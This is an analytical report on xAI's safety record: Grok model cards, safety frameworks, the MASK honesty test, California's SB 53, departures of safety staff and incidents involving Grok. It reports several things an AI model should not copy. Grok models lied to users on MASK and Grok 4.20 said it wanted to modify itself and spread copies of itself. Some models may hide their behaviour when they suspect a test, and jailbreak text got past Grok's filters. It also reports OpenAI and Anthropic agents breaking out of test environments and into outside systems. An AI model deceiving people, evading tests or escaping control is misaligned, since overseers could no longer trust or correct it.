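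The later cards have improved in some ways. For Grok 4.6, xAI added tests using long conversations in which an attacker gradually tries to talk the model out of its rules. It also compared nearly every safety score with Grok 4.5's, including some that got worse. For example, compliance on one standard set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. But xAI left out the test of political and other bias on which Grok 4.5 had scored 20.4%.

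The first Grok 4.5 card also shows signs of haste. It stated that xAI had run its multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge with safeguards on. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), as revised six days later on 20 July, gave the same scores, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry, but stated that the safeguards had been off. High scores with safeguards off show only that the model has dangerous knowledge, whereas high scores with safeguards on would suggest that ordinary users could extract it.

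The revision corrected one comparison badly skewed in Grok's favour. The first card gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on a test of hacking ability because the model had refused the tasks, and the revised card gives 78.1%. The revision also introduced an error. It lists Grok 4.5's score on a web-search test as 38.4%, the same figure as for a database test on the previous page, and the Grok 4.6 card returns to the original 85.3%. The search error is harmless and easy to spot, but outsiders have no similar way of catching a mistake in an internal test of biological weapons knowledge.

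### Did anyone outside test the models before release?

xAI let third parties test an early version of Grok 4.20 by attacking its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and by looking for deception and scheming. The company does not name the testers, report what they found or make clear whether they had finished before the February beta.

For Grok 4.6, xAI let outside evaluators use a version without restrictions and wrote that they "corroborated" its own results on hacking. xAI again doesn't name the evaluators or say when they did the testing, which may have been before or after the release. At the end of the same card, xAI thanks 14 organisations by name for running benchmarks, but nearly all of them measured how useful Grok is. The exception in the safety section is Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

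Publishing details of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, which can justify keeping some findings secret. That risk doesn't explain withholding a tester's name or overall verdict. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 named Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version. xAI has published no comparable finding, favourable or unfavourable, from an outsider.

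### The safety framework arrives late

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft, published on 10 February 2025 during the French summit. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, so it did not cover Grok 3, which came out a week later. xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out that 10 May had passed without one.

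xAI published the final framework on 20 August, 102 days late and on the same date as the Grok 4 card. It had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a finished framework or a card. On 31 December it published a new version of the framework, titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and in its 2026 cards it measures Grok's dangerous knowledge against that version's thresholds.

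### SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. xAI almost certainly qualifies, given the size of its data centres and the revenue of its parent companies.

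Such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

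The law requires companies to disclose the extent of any outside testing, but it doesn't require such testing or give the state power to block a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the $1.25 trillion valuation of SpaceX and xAI at their merger.

Judged by the dates alone, xAI appears to have missed the law's deadline at least twice, with Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5. Under the law, sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. xAI might argue that this exception covers the February beta of Grok 4.20, although the beta was open to paying customers, which weakens the argument. The exception does not cover Grok 4.5, which xAI launched as a commercial product. For either model, xAI may have published the required information somewhere other than in the cards.

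The missing alignment audit may also be a problem. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or very large losses. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 report on honesty and sycophancy, which relate indirectly to this risk, but neither assesses whether the model might escape control. Unless xAI has published such an assessment elsewhere, its cards became less complete on this point after the law took effect.

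### How much of the improvement was voluntary?

The strongest evidence that xAI improved by choice is that it published the Grok 4.1 card with the model, about six weeks before SB 53 took effect. Musk had also publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so he did not object in principle to this kind of regulation.

Other dates suggest that regulation had more influence on when xAI published its safety documents. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Days earlier, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, which calls for a framework and a report on each of the riskiest models. xAI published its final framework and the Grok 4 model card 18 days after the duties began. Because this also followed public criticism in July, the effects of the two pressures are hard to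 separate. The influence of regulation is clearer for the December framework, which xAI published the day before California's SB 53 took effect and gave a title close to the law's term, "frontier AI framework". In the same week, xAI sued California over another transparency law, which requires developers to summarise their training data.

Yet legal pressure can't explain everything, because xAI was less punctual in the first half of 2026 than in November 2025. If it had just been obeying the law, the delays should have ended in January.

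Demand from business customers probably explains much of the rest. xAI offered Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 first to programmers and businesses and delayed adding them to its consumer apps. Companies that let an agent work on their own code want to know how reliable it is, which was essentially Forkast's complaint. This would explain why the cards grew so quickly after April 2026 and why most of the added material covers benchmarks that no law requires. It would also explain why xAI could easily drop the alignment audit, since a firm choosing a programming tool has less reason than Musk to ask whether the model might one day resist its developer.

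## Do xAI's safety rules address the dangers Musk describes?

xAI's written rules have covered loss of control, the danger at the centre of Musk's warnings, since their first draft in February 2025. But the only firm limit xAI ever set on it concerned how often Grok lied in a test, and xAI dropped that limit in June 2026. Its rules on biological and chemical weapons are more developed, though they have gaps too.

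### How the rules work

xAI has published at least four versions of its safety framework. It issued a draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in February 2025 and the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced that in December, and a rewritten edition (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

In the August version, which shows the basic design, xAI divided the dangers into malicious use, meaning people using Grok to do harm, and loss of control. For malicious use, it focused on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI measured Grok's dangerous knowledge with public tests, but no score on them would have blocked a release. Instead, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1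 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

xAI used three safeguards meant to keep Grok under that limit. It trained the model to refuse, repeated the refusal policy in the system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before any conversation), and ran filters that blocked conversations about five stages of making a weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. For hacking, xAI relied on refusals alone, because outside testers had found Grok less capable than a human professional.

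xAI didn't specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 included attempts to trick the model, as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) points out. This matters a great deal. When xAI tested Grok 4.1's filter, it missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology, but 20% when the tester added text designed to override the safeguards. The model itself may have refused some of the requests that got through, so these figures don't prove a breach. AI Lab Watch, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, also found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI had published the framework. Grok later began to refuse. One answer can't establish a rate, but a plainly worded request for a nerve agent ought to be the easy case.

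To guard against loss of control, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of its answers on a test called MASK. As safeguards, xAI trained Grok to be honest and to obey some instructions over others, and used a system prompt to tell it not to deceive users.

xAI assigned responsibility for each risk to a "risk owner", but it named no committee, no person with a veto and no procedure for approving a release. In December it also gave the risk owners the job of auditing compliance, so the people managing a risk would check their own management. Nor did xAI say what would follow if a model exceeded a limit, beyond the implication that it shouldn't deploy the model. Even that had an exception, since xAI allowed that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks that a test had identified.

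### What changed between versions

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Malicious use; loss of control | Same | Same | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; loss of control |
| Numerical limits | Eleven examples, none final | Two | Same two | None |
| Named tests for loss of control | Lying; attitudes to power, self-propagation and being modified | Lying; sycophancy | Same | None |
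| Activities the limits or risk judgement govern | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Development, release and use |
| Shutting down a system that raises the risk of catastrophe | xAI "would" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" | xAI "may" |

Six of the draft's example limits concerned dangerous knowledge or hacking skill, and Grok 4 exceeded all six when it came out that July. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a score of 60% on a test of practical virology, for which the draft had suggested a limit of 15%. Four more limits concerned a model's values, such as whether it would seek power or resist being changed. In August, xAI dropped these ten limits and kept only the eleventh, on lying, which Grok 4 met.

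xAI may have had an innocent reason for dropping some of these limits. A model that knows a lot about viruses can still be safe to offer if it reliably refuses to share what it knows, so xAI limited the model's answers instead of its knowledge. AI Lab Watch accepts this reasoning for biology and chemistry. The reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, where xAI set no limit on answers, or to the four limits on values, which xAI didn't replace.

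The draft numbers were also only placeholders, and xAI had not made clear whether they applied before or after it added safeguards, so Grok 4 didn't break a rule. But the episode reflects poorly on the remaining limits, because xAI kept the number for only one test, which Grok could pass.

xAI made smaller changes in the December version. It added California's definition of catastrophic risk and said it would review risks such as "oversight evasion" before using a model widely inside the company. The review is a useful addition because a model could cause trouble inside a laboratory before any customer sees it. However, xAI specified no test or limit for the review.

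In June 2026, xAI rewrote the framework along the lines of the European Union's code of practice. For the first time, it said it would proceed with developing a model, as well as releasing or using it, only if it judged the risks acceptable. This is the closest any version comes to a commitment to halt training, and it is also closer to what xAI had promised in Seoul.

At the same time, xAI removed its numerical limits and every named test. It refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of danger but doesn't say what they are. It lists three measures it may take to keep risks acceptable: restricting access, adding controls for certain users and carrying out another assessment. So xAI's stopping rule is broader than before, but the company hasn't published what test result would trigger it.

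### What it means to lie in 49 answers out of 100

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model says what it believes when pressured to lie. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, helped create it. The tester asks each question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally in a separate conversation. The model has lied if its neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them.

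In one example that AI Lab Watch reproduces, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK counts the answer as a lie if the model says yes here but no when asked neutrally. A model that believed the zoo had mammoths would be wrong, but MASK would not count its answer as a lie.

Under xAI's limit, a model could lie in 49 of 100 such answers and pass. The other 51 didn't have to be honest either, because they could include evasions, refusals and answers to questions on which the model had no settled belief. Grok 2, for instance, lied 63% of the time and gave honest answers only 14% of the time.

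| Model | Dishonesty rate | Result against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Passed |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Failed, but xAI released it |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Passed |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Passed |
| Grok 4.20, single-agent mode | 27%, on a modified test | Passed |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent mode | No result | Unknown |

Grok 4 lied in 43% of its answers even though its system prompt told it to be honest. In its reasoning mode, Grok 4.1 passed the test by about one percentage point. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

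xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, a week after adopting the limit. A later edition of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records xAI's reasons for thinking the release safe. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The exception for beneficial releases might cover this, but xAI did not directly acknowledge that the model had exceeded the limit. A coding agent is also an odd product to excuse from a rule about loss of control, because it writes and runs software with less supervision than a chatbot gets.

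Grok 4.20's improvement on MASK is hard to interpret. xAI said it had modified the test but didn't explain how, and it compared the new score with the 43% it had published for Grok 4 under the original test. The two scores are comparable only if the modification would not have changed Grok 4's score. xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 might be more honest because it was better at following instructions. It published no score for the multi-agent mode, because MASK's prompts interfered with the instructions given to each agent, but it still offered that mode to users.

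SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 with another variant, MASK-Rectified, and later corrected Grok 4.6's MASK result. By then the limit no longer applied, so no score on either model could have counted as a failure. No score is known for Grok 4.7.

### Musk's scenarios and the rules

Musk worries about much more than lying. The table compares three of his scenarios with xAI's rules. The "general rule" in the last column is xAI's June 2026 promise to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable.

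| Scenario | Closest test | Numerical limit | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seizes military systems | Tests of hacking skill | None, apart from draft examples | General rule |
| AI escapes its restrictions | MASK; the alignment audit of Grok 4.20 | Under 50% on MASK, until June 2026 | No deployment above the MASK limit, with exceptions; then the general rule |
| AI improves itself beyond control | Test of AI research skill | None | General rule |

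An AI would need to be good at hacking to take over military systems, so the hacking tests are relevant. But xAI's hacking rules are mainly about people who use Grok to attack computers, and xAI has published no test of whether Grok would try to seize military systems on its own initiative. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. The best model in SpaceXAI's comparison scored 83.8%. In June 2026 xAI added filters and monitoring to its stated defences against hacking, but it did not say what score would make it hold a model back.

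xAI and Musk describe the second scenario in strikingly different terms. In the June 2026 framework, xAI calls exact scenarios of loss of control "speculative", including one in which a superintelligent system escapes its developers. Two months later, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably escape human control. Both could be right, since an event can be likely while its details remain unpredictable. But a company that shared its founder's confidence would have a strong reason to decide beforehand which warning signs would make it stop.

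xAI found one possible warning sign in Grok 4.20. When it asked the model what it would do without any duties or constraints, Grok expressed a desire to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and propagate itself. This is weak evidence about what Grok would actually do, because language models learn from a great deal of science fiction and the question invites that sort of answer. Still, xAI had proposed limits on closely related tendencies in its 2025 draft. Had it developed them, it could have checked whether the answer reflected a consistent pattern, and would have had a number to compare it with.

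The gap is widest for self-improvement. SpaceXAI tested how well Grok 4.5 could automate parts of training and evaluating new versions of itself, using 29 tasks that its own engineers face. It presented a high score as a selling point for AI researchers, but has not specified in any of its frameworks what score would be too high. OpenAI has written a threshold for self-improvement. Its example was an AI that let it make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its critical thresholds.

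### The critics and the best defence

AI Lab Watch objects to the choice of MASK even more than to the limit of one in two. The worst kind of misaligned model might have secret goals but behave well so that people trust and deploy it, and such a model could pass any honesty test it recognised. xAI partly conceded this in its 2025 frameworks, where it wrote that a system might change its behaviour if it recognised a test. In the later alignment audit, Grok 4.20 voiced a suspicion 9% of the time that it was being tested, and xAI cautioned that the model might also have had suspicions it didn't voice.

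AI Lab Watch also argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model puts helpfulness before honesty. The model lies because its instructions push it towards a particular answer, which is weak evidence of whether it would pursue goals of its own. This objection makes Grok's high scores less alarming, but it also makes a low score less reassuring, so xAI couldn't have fixed the rule just by lowering the limit to, say, 10%. AI Lab Watch prefers alignment audits, or safeguards that would still work if the model were misaligned. xAI did audit Grok 4.20, but it set no pass mark.

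In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and marked companies down for saying "may" instead of "will". At least two other researchers reviewed the scores.

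| Area | xAI | Median of the twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 16% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% |

These scores apply to the August 2025 framework. xAI was slightly below the median overall and last on safeguards and monitoring, partly because it gave no details of its security against theft. But it was above the median on identifying risks, and Stelling and colleagues called its account of the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon the best in the industry. They scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

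The strongest defence of xAI is that it had measurable limits when most of its competitors did not. Stelling and colleagues report that no company specified a measurable standard for its safeguards, and give a minimum refusal rate as an example of one. This seems harsh on xAI, whose limit of 1 in 20 on restricted queries was a similar rule. Publishing a number also exposes a company to embarrassment. Nobody could have caught Grok Code Fast 1 exceeding xAI's limit on dishonesty if the company had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptable".

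xAI's competitors also leave themselves plenty of discretion. OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them take account of other companies' weaker precautions, and Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned models as exploratory. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%, the joint highest score, for having a policy to stop if safeguards prove inadequate, even though xAI hedged that promise heavily. xAI's 2025 rules were therefore weak mainly compared with what Musk says is at stake, and less so compared with other companies' rules.

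That defence has become harder to make. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for loss of control, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists capability thresholds for both loss of control and advanced autonomy. xAI has published no equivalent. It can fairly reply that it has called its frameworks provisional from the start, and that the science of testing for loss of control is immature. But provisional rules can also get weaker. In August 2025, and again in December, xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds, but six months later it removed the two it had.

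## Who does safety work at xAI, and what happened when Grok failed?

Since June 2026, xAI's safety rules have contained no numerical limits, so staff have to judge case by case whether a risk is acceptable. xAI has had few people to do this. For most of 2025, its AI safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) attributes that figure to two sources and compares it with the dozens of people doing similar work at OpenAI and other rivals.

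### Departures and hiring

The team's size probably helps explain the mistakes in xAI's early model cards. It also meant that a few resignations could do a lot of damage.

| Person | Role | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder and chief engineer | August 2025 |
| Devin Kim | Engineer who says he pressed for more safety work | September 2025 |
| Vincent Stark | Head of product safety | Announced December 2025 |
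| Norman Mu | Head of safety in post-training (the later phase of training, which shapes a model's behaviour) and reasoning | Announced December 2025 |
| Alex Chen | Head of post-training for personality and model behaviour | Announced December 2025 |
| Jimmy Ba | Co-founder who led research and safety | February 2026 |

*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold) names the three who announced their departures in December. One of Gold's sources said that around the same time Musk held a meeting at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. The timing suggests a disagreement, but none of the three is known to have given that as a reason for leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba was responsible for both improving the models and making them safe until he left.

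Babuschkin left to start his investment firm and spoke warmly of Musk. xAI had twelve founders, including Musk, and half had left by mid-February 2026. On 16 March, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that Musk was rebuilding the company from the ground up. His last two co-founders have since left.

The founders' exits are weaker evidence about safety than they might seem. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, reported that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced within a week that they were leaving. Some wanted to start companies, and the merger with SpaceX had just made their shares more valuable. One former employee complained only that all AI laboratories were building the same thing and that it was boring. Musk said he had let some people go in a reorganisation.

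xAI began recruiting for the safety team again in early 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images. One of the new engineers was to build software that would detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Another advertisement, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, offered shifts at an office in Bastrop, Texas, and warned applicants that they might see pornography and violent threats. This looks like content moderation, which xAI plainly needed, but it is a different job from testing whether a model would help to make a pathogen or resist correction. No current headcount is known for either kind of work.

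xAI has published little safety research. Its model cards and frameworks are the main public record of its safety work, and the honesty test MASK came largely from researchers outside the company.

### "A dead org"

The best-known account of safety at xAI is *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), which The Verge published on 13 February 2026. Field quoted two former employees. One, who had left earlier that year, said "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let the safety team go and that little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. He added that people often used a company-wide group chat that included Musk to decide what to release.

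The second former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot. By his account, engineers put their changes straight into the live product, and for a long time no human reviewed them. He also said Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

Both men spoke anonymously, the first because he feared retaliation, so readers can't tell whether they worked near the safety team or left on bad terms. Neither had first-hand experience of how xAI worked after its February reorganisation. "Zero safety" can't be literally true of the months that followed, because by April somebody at xAI had run the safety tests on Grok 4.20. Their account is more believable as a description of a collapsed team than as a claim that nobody did any safety work.

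Field also noticed that none of the four areas on Musk's new organisation chart was safety. This is only weak support, since a chart of product groups could easily leave out other functions. Much of the later coverage, including The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and Futurism's *Safety Last*, only repeats what the same two people told The Verge.

Siddiqui and colleagues provide better corroboration, having interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Musk's own response also supports this, since he did not deny that xAI lacked a safety department, but argued that it shouldn't have one.

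### "Everyone's job is safety"

Musk had replied by 15 February 2026 that safety was everyone's job (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*). He dismissed separate safety departments as fake, powerless and meant to calm outsiders. He pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, and claimed that they made the safest car and rocket.

He has a point that safety departments can be powerless. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Engineers who build a product may also know its weaknesses better than a separate group that sees it just before release.

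But Tesla and SpaceX do have safety specialists. SpaceX has a vice-president for build and flight reliability. Hans Koenigsmann held that post until 2021, and his successor, Bill Gerstenmaier, had run human spaceflight at NASA. Tesla has a crash laboratory and engineers who specialise in protecting a car's occupants. Musk may have meant that neither company has a detached department whose main job is to object. That is a fairer description, but it doesn't follow that a company can do without people whose main responsibility is safety.

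Government agencies also oversee SpaceX and Tesla. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses SpaceX's launches and can ground a rocket after an accident. NASA certified SpaceX's crew capsule before regular flights with astronauts began. In December 2023, under pressure from the American road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. xAI does not need a comparable licence to release Grok, even under SB 53.

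SpaceX's engineering method is the strongest part of the comparison. The company flies hardware early, often without a crew, and learns from failures. It traced the loss of a Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 to a strut and the loss of another in 2016 to a helium tank, and each time made changes before flying again. This method works well when a failure is obvious and limited, and investigators survive to study the wreckage.

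Many of Grok's failures are like that, and xAI could reasonably apply the same method to them. Loss of control is different, because a model that recognised that it was being tested might hide the problem, and if humans went extinct, no one would be left to learn from it. Musk made a similar point to the state governors in 2017.

Weaker models may give plenty of survivable warnings first, as he could reply, but somebody has to look for them. xAI looked for such warnings in its alignment audit of Grok 4.20, then left the audit out of its next two model cards.

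When responsibility is shared, people may also not know whom to tell about a problem. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact with their concerns. xAI's 2025 frameworks gave each major risk an owner, so the company seems to accept, at least on paper, that specific people should be responsible.

### The engineer who says xAI fired him

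If safety is everyone's job, any engineer should be able to raise concerns without being fired. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he was fired for doing so. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court, alleging that he had complained repeatedly about xAI's failure to prioritise safety in developing Grok. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that he had warned about discrimination and information linked to weapons. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety.

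These are allegations from one side of a dispute. TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) notes that Kim filed the suit days before SpaceX listed its shares, when bad publicity could do the most damage. The timing gave him leverage but doesn't affect whether he is right. Messages he wrote at the time would be much better evidence, because he left three months before the scandal over sexualised images and could not have written them with hindsight. No public response from xAI, ruling or settlement is known.

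### July 2025: antisemitic posts

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok was significantly improved. Four days later, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress complained in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

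xAI apologised on 12 July and gave an unusually specific explanation. It had changed the code that supplied instructions to Grok's account on X, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The change brought back old instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. When users posted extremist material, Grok therefore answered in kind. The faulty code was live for about 16 hours. xAI removed it, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.

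The July change was at least the third change to Grok's instructions to cause trouble that year. In February, Grok ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without getting confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, and promised to stop staff from altering the instructions without review and to have a team monitor Grok around the clock. The July change came less than two months later, so either the new review approved it or the review didn't cover that part of the code.

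The hateful posts were not an example of loss of control, since Grok was following its instructions and xAI could switch off the bad instructions. They still matter for catastrophic risk in one respect, because system prompts were among the safeguards in the framework xAI published six weeks later. If a company loses track of what its prompts contain, that safeguard is weaker than its framework suggests.

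### December 2025: sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. By the end of the month, users were tagging Grok under pictures of women and asking it to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children.

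The company had plenty of warning. Someone who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to "undress" people had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. A post about the problem drew more than 27 million views in June. X's safety teams repeatedly told management that the AI tools could produce illegal images. Part of the difficulty was technical, because X normally caught child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, which would not include a newly edited picture.

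The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The two groups' findings aren't directly comparable, because AI Forensics also counted images that weren't sexualised. Both groups judged age by appearance, so their figures for minors are rough. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, but his statement did not cover sexualised images of minors who were not naked.

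xAI was slow to respond. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) points out that an "apology" quoted in the press was text Grok had generated at a user's request, and that the company itself had not acknowledged the problem by 2 January. The next day Musk said that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 January that Grok had limited image generation to paying subscribers. By 14 January, according to CNN's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026), Grok's account on X was handling such requests differently. The worst of the episode therefore lasted between two and three weeks.

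X then said it would block revealing images of real people in places where such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the app afterwards. On 22 January, Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which reviewed whether Grok was safe for young people. Branch recounts in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (2026) that authorities in several countries opened investigations and French officials searched X's Paris offices.

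Grok did what people asked it to do, so the images are almost no evidence of whether it would escape control. They are better evidence of how xAI treats warnings. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build safeguards that check an image for children, but that these make a product slower and more expensive and sometimes block harmless requests. xAI's staff had warned the company beforehand, but it acted mainly after a public outcry. Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads rose by 72% between December and the first 19 days of January.

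Someone deciding whether to delay a frontier model over a worrying test result would face a similar choice, probably with more money at stake and no public outcry pushing them to act. Musk might well take such a warning more seriously than he took the sexual images, because he fears extinction, but nothing xAI has published shows that the company would.

### July 2026: uploads of users' code

Grok Build is a tool that lets Grok read and write software on a programmer's own computer. Like its competitors, it has to send some code to its maker's servers. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) found that version 0.2.93 was also sending entire code repositories, including every tracked file and the record of past changes, to a storage account controlled by xAI.

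The researcher, who publishes as cereblab, intercepted the tool's traffic. In one test with 12 gigabytes of random files, the tool sent 192 kilobytes to the model and at least 5.1 gigabytes to storage before the researcher stopped it. In another, cereblab told Grok not to open any files, then recovered the full text of an unopened file from the upload. When Grok read a file of fake passwords planted for the test, it sent them unredacted. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it controlled training. These tests do not prove that xAI trained on the code or that anyone there read it.

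TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had advertised that no code would leave the user's machine. cereblab found no such uploads from Anthropic's and OpenAI's equivalent tools.

The uploads stopped within about a day of cereblab publishing the findings on 12 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that xAI turned them off from its own servers, without updating the program, so it could have turned them back on in the same way. The company pointed users to a privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that it controlled how long xAI kept data and did not stop the tool from sending it. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that xAI also stopped keeping users' data by default and, on 15 July, published the tool's source code with the old upload function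 disabled.

Publishing the code was an improvement because outsiders can now inspect what the program is designed to send. But they can't inspect xAI's servers, and no independent auditor has confirmed the deletion. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many people the uploads had affected or how long xAI had stored the data. It's also unclear when the uploads began.

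xAI hasn't explained why it copied whole repositories. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, guesses that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier, but argues that old versions of the code and files of passwords would not have helped with that. He also asks why nobody on the teams that built the feature objected. That question is awkward for a company where safety is supposed to be everyone's job.

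Grok appears to have obeyed the instruction not to open the file. In a control test, text from a forbidden file never appeared in the traffic to the model. Ordinary software written by xAI's engineers copied the repositories separately. The failure is therefore evidence about privacy, security and product review at xAI, and has almost no bearing on whether an AI system might escape human control.

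## What did xAI do when other laboratories slowed down in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, other laboratories' models escaped their operators' control, which did not happen in any of Grok's known failures. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, during tests the company had set up wrongly. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. According to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. He wanted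 the leading developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could test each new model properly, but he did not want a halt, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

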